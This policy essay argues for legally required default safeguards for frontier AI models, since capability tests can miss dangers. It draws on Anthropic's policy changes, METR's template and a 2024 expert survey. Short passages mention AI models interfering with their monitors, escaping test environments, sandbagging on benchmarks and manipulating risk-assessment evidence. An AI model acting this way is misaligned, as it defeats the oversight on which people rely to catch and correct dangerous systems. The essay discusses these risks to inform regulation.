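A safety margin helps when a test slightly underestimates a model. It is the weakest of the default safeguards because it starts from the test score, and it can't make up for an error as large as the one with GPT-4 Turbo. Nobody knows how large the margin should be, either. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer, which the company dropped in October 2024 because the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to determine its size.

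Barnett and Thiergart want limits much more conservative than would be needed if tests were reliable. They also expect that when a model crosses a limit, its developer will be under pressure to find a quick, incomplete fix or to argue that the tests are too crude to justify a halt. A company could make that argument even if it had relied on an equally crude test to release its previous model.

Securing a model's weights helps if the model turns out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested, because the developer can still correct the mistake as long as nobody else has a copy. RAND, a research organisation, grades security by the attackers it should stop. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for company policies that METR does not present as ideal, calls for RAND's level 3, enough to stop most malicious attackers, before a developer builds a model able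 to help non-experts make weapons that cause mass casualties. That timing is right, because a thief can take the weights before the release tests have finished. But the developer can't test a model before it exists, which is a good reason to tie the security requirement to compute.

Weight security can fail against the strongest attackers. RAND's level 5, which aims to stop top-priority operations by the most capable institutions, is "currently not possible", according to a RAND report quoted by Anthropic (2026). Employees are another weak point. In May 2025, the month it switched on its level 3 protections, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that a weapons threat was more likely to come from many people getting around the model's safeguards than from theft by a few employees. That may be right, but a law that required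 only "appropriate security" would let every company choose which attackers to leave out. The law could instead name the attackers that the security has to stop.

### Staged release, monitoring and incident reports

In a staged release, a developer starts with few users and applications, and adds more as monitoring gives it reason to be confident. This catches problems that show up in ordinary use but not in tests, though it is unlikely to reveal rare misuse.

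A waiting period does something similar inside a company. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines possible American legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a highly capable model to improve future models. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily.

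If a hidden problem had a one-in-thirty chance of appearing on any given day, the chance of seeing it would be 38% within 14 days, 87% within 60 days and 95% within 90 days. These figures assume that people are using and watching the model during that time, since no problem would appear in a model that sat unused on a server.

Monitoring how people use a model guards against dangers that the developer knew about but underestimated. METR's template combines it with identity checks. If an unidentified user asks for advanced help with chemistry or biology, the developer can pass the request to a weaker model. People and software also look for signs of weapons work, ban the users responsible and, where necessary, inform the police. Monitoring reduces users' privacy, because the developer has to examine conversations that are almost all innocent.

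A monitor often has the same blind spots as the test. If evaluators didn't think of a route to a weapon, the people who wrote the monitoring rules probably didn't either. A capable model may also interfere with its monitor, as agents inside OpenAI were able to do.

Incident reports come too late for the first victims, but they can prevent the same failure elsewhere. If one developer reports that its model escaped a test environment through a flaw in common software, its competitors can fix the flaw that week. Reporting helps only if the developer notices the incident and the law covers near misses. The regulator also needs enough staff to read the reports, since it could overlook important ones if developers must report every anomaly.

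### Powers to withdraw, and liability

A regulator with the power to restrict or withdraw a system can act on a danger that the tests missed and that became apparent only after release. Amodei's outline would let the authorities block training or use when a model's abilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. But if the regulator needs a test showing that the model is dangerous, it cannot use this power when the tests miss the danger. A law could instead allow a short suspension, say 30 days, on reasonable suspicion, and require the developer to answer the suspicion in that time.

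The company also has to be able to obey an order to shut down a model. A hospital that uses the model to sort emergency calls can't lose it overnight without a replacement, and a regulator who knows this will hesitate to give the order. Developers should therefore practise shutdowns with the customers who depend most on their models.

Liability covers every kind of danger that tests miss, because nobody has to list the dangers in advance. According to InfoCom, Amodei would keep it even for companies that comply with the new rules. Compulsory insurance would provide some money if a disaster cost more than the company owns, and insurers could charge more to companies with poor safeguards. But an insurer with no history of claims might base its prices on the developer's test scores, and it would then charge too little to cover a dangerous model that had passed its tests.

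### What is left once the weights are public?

Several of these safeguards work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Those safeguards all fail if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them.

| Safeguard | What remains once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|
| Safety margin | Nothing, unless it influenced the decision to publish |
| Weight security | Nothing for this model |
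| Staged release | Only what the developer learned in the earlier stages |
| Monitoring and filters | The developer's own service, but not other people's copies |
| Incident reporting | Reports from victims and hosting companies; the developer sees little |
| Power to withdraw | Orders against known services, but not against private copies |
| Liability | A possible claim against the developer, though others may have modified the model |

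A clean test result is a particularly poor reason to publish a model's weights. METR's template rules out publication for models that reach its tier for chemical and biological weapons. Another possible default is to require a period of monitored service before any advanced model's weights become public. Researchers and small companies that benefit from open models would have to wait, but they would still get the weights if nothing went wrong.

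Other safeguards can fail together without a theft. In its policy, Anthropic considers a future in which AI systems do much of the research behind a company's risk assessments and are good at hiding evidence. A model that could make test results misleading might then do the same to monitoring and incident reports. Anthropic recommends that developers in that situation examine whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. Protections that don't rely on AI judgement, such as a physical limit on network access, would be less vulnerable to such manipulation.

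### Precaution without proof

Some developers have already added safeguards to models without proof that the models were dangerous. METR's template lists three such models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Each developer acted after deciding that its model might have reached the company's threshold for help with biological weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" risk without having shown that it was.

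Anthropic had already made such decisions more likely by changing its policy. The original version relied on tests chosen in advance. From October 2024, the company required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. An inconclusive test, which could previously have left a model without protection, then led to more protection.

Test results have often been inconclusive. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick biology tests. The company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. If a law required safeguards only after tests proved that the risk was high, they might therefore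 be delayed for several generations of models.

METR's template turns the three companies' caution into a presumption. A model that does about as well as theirs on the same kind of biology benchmarks counts as having reached the tier unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, shows otherwise. A model that underperformed on purpose could still avoid the presumption, but the developer could no longer treat its own uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

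Anthropic says it introduced its level 3 safeguards at "reasonable costs", though it published no figure with that claim. Still, at least one developer was able to stay in business while protecting a model before it had established how dangerous the model was.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's precaution was voluntary, and in February 2026 it rewrote the policy behind it. In the earlier policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version removed this language. Anthropic also moved stronger protection against theft by states from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry, though it kept the protections it already had.

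Anthropic's old promise was never as firm as many people thought, because a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent protection.

The version in force since July 2026 commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace all of its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race against a less careful rival, a situation Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for.

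Anthropic's main reason is that a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. According to Williams and Freund, the company also had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. Williams and Freund were also rather negative at first, but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to promise less.

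Even after dropping the promise, Anthropic announced in November that it had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had forced the delay. The company may well be as cautious as before.

But legislators can't rely on a voluntary policy like Anthropic's, which the company revised eight times in under three years. Anyone who left a pause requirement out of a law in 2024 because Anthropic had promised to pause would have lost the protection in February 2026, without a vote or a public hearing. The company's explanation also supports legislation. If it can't keep a safeguard because its rivals might skip it, a law that binds the rivals removes that reason, at least within one country.

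Amodei now argues for such a law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. InfoCom reports his view that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. Some critics want more, including Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

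### What experts thought in 2024

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked experts which of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They invited 303 people, and 76 answered. For each measure, the table gives the lowest and highest share of respondents, across the four risks, who agreed that it would work.

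| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Outside review of how the company tests | 63–83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Limits set by a third party that force a halt | 51–78% |

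Incident reporting had the most support among the experts. This is encouraging for default safeguards, because a developer can report incidents whatever its tests show. But several of the other popular measures are forms of testing or checks on testing. Almost two-thirds of the experts included outside audits in their ten best measures. Advanced security for model weights got a mixed response.

The differences between the top few measures mean little. Even in a random sample, which this was not, a result of 70% from 76 answers would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. Only 7.9% of respondents worked in industry. Uuk and colleagues also told everyone to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. The survey therefore shows which measures experts liked in principle when the leading models were GPT-4o and Claude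 3.5.

Newer evidence comes mostly from developers. For example, in an Anthropic exercise, monitoring caught the planted flaw that the company's audit had missed. Anthropic has also compared automated red-teaming with bug bounties. Neither the exercise nor the comparison measures how much serious harm a safeguard prevents.

### When does a safeguard pay for itself?

The earlier example of 1,000 models, 50 of them with a dangerous flaw, can show when a default safeguard is worth its cost. After a test that catches 70% of the flaws, 965 models have clean results, but 15 of them (about 1.6%) are flawed. Suppose every flaw leads to a disaster unless something stops it, and a safeguard that costs $10 million per model stops 80% of these disasters. Requiring it for all 965 models would cost $9.65 billion and prevent 12 disasters, or about $800 million per disaster prevented. The safeguard is worth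 its cost if a disaster would cost more than that, or about 80 times the safeguard's price per model.

If the test catches only 30% of the flaws, 985 models pass and 35 of them are flawed. The safeguard would then cost $9.85 billion and prevent 28 disasters, or about $350 million per disaster prevented.

| Detection rate of the test | Risk left after a clean result | The safeguard pays if the harm exceeds its cost by a factor of |
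|---|---|---|
| No test | 5% | 25 |
| 30% | 3.6% | 35 |
| 70% | 1.6% | 80 |
| 95% | 0.26% | 480 |

In general, a safeguard is justified if the potential harm exceeds its cost divided by the product of the remaining risk and the share of harm it prevents. If a safeguard prevented only 20% of the harm, the harm would have to be about 320 times the cost after the 70% test. If only one flawed model in ten would cause a disaster, every factor in the table would be ten times as large. The $10 million safeguard would then be justified only for a potential disaster causing at least about $8 billion in harm, which a severe pandemic would far exceed.

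The calculation also shows why a developer may not buy the safeguard unless the law requires it. Suppose the disaster would cost society $1 billion, but the developer would have to pay only $50 million of that. After the 70% test, the safeguard saves society about $12.4 million on average, which is more than it costs, but saves the developer only about $620,000.

### Safe systems, small companies and delays

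One objection is that nearly all of this money is spent on models that were never dangerous. In the example, 950 of the 965 models with clean results had no flaw. Most smoke alarms are never needed either, but they are cheap. The objection is strong against expensive safeguards for moderate harms. The table shows that after a test with a proven 95% detection rate, a $10 million safeguard against a $1 billion harm costs more than it is worth.

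Smaller companies have a stronger complaint. A safeguard that costs $10 million uses 0.02% of a company's revenue if it earns $50 billion, but a third if it earns $30 million. Anthropic, which would benefit if rules kept small rivals out, says in its policy that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, and suggests that one risk analysis could cover a whole group of models. But a blanket exemption for small companies would be a mistake, because a small company can run a dangerous model that it copied or trained cheaply. Exempting companies that only build on a large developer's service would be safer, since the large developer's safeguards already cover the model.

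Delaying a model can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. For example, if a model would help doctors save 100 lives a month, a safeguard that delays it by three months would result in 300 more deaths. If there is also a 1.6% risk that the model causes 100,000 deaths, and the safeguard prevents 80% of that harm, it would save about 1,280 lives on average, so the delay would be worth it. If the disaster would kill 10,000 people instead, the safeguard would save about 128 lives on average, and the delay would do more harm than good.

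The safeguards differ in how much they delay a release. Monitoring and incident reporting barely delay it once the systems for them are in place. A staged release can begin with hospitals. Amodei's waiting period would apply to the use of a model in AI research but not to its use by doctors. Delay can also hurt defenders, because the models that can find security flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who have to fix them. This is a reason to give defenders early access under supervision.

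Default safeguards could also weaken the incentive to test well. A developer that must pay for monitoring whatever its tests show gains less from a good result, so it may buy the cheapest test that satisfies the law. But duties that depend on test results create a worse incentive, because the developer saves money by not finding the danger. Anthropic had that incentive under its old policy. When default safeguards are already in place, a worrying result adds less expense, so the developer has less reason to avoid finding one.

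A law can still reward better tests. It could require secure weights, monitoring and the power to withdraw a model whatever the results, so that people can notice and correct anything the tests missed. It could let a developer apply to have more expensive safeguards relaxed once an independent body has confirmed by measurement that the test detects the danger in question at a high rate. The developer could then save money by raising that rate from 30% to 95%, but not by reporting a clean result from a test that nobody had checked.
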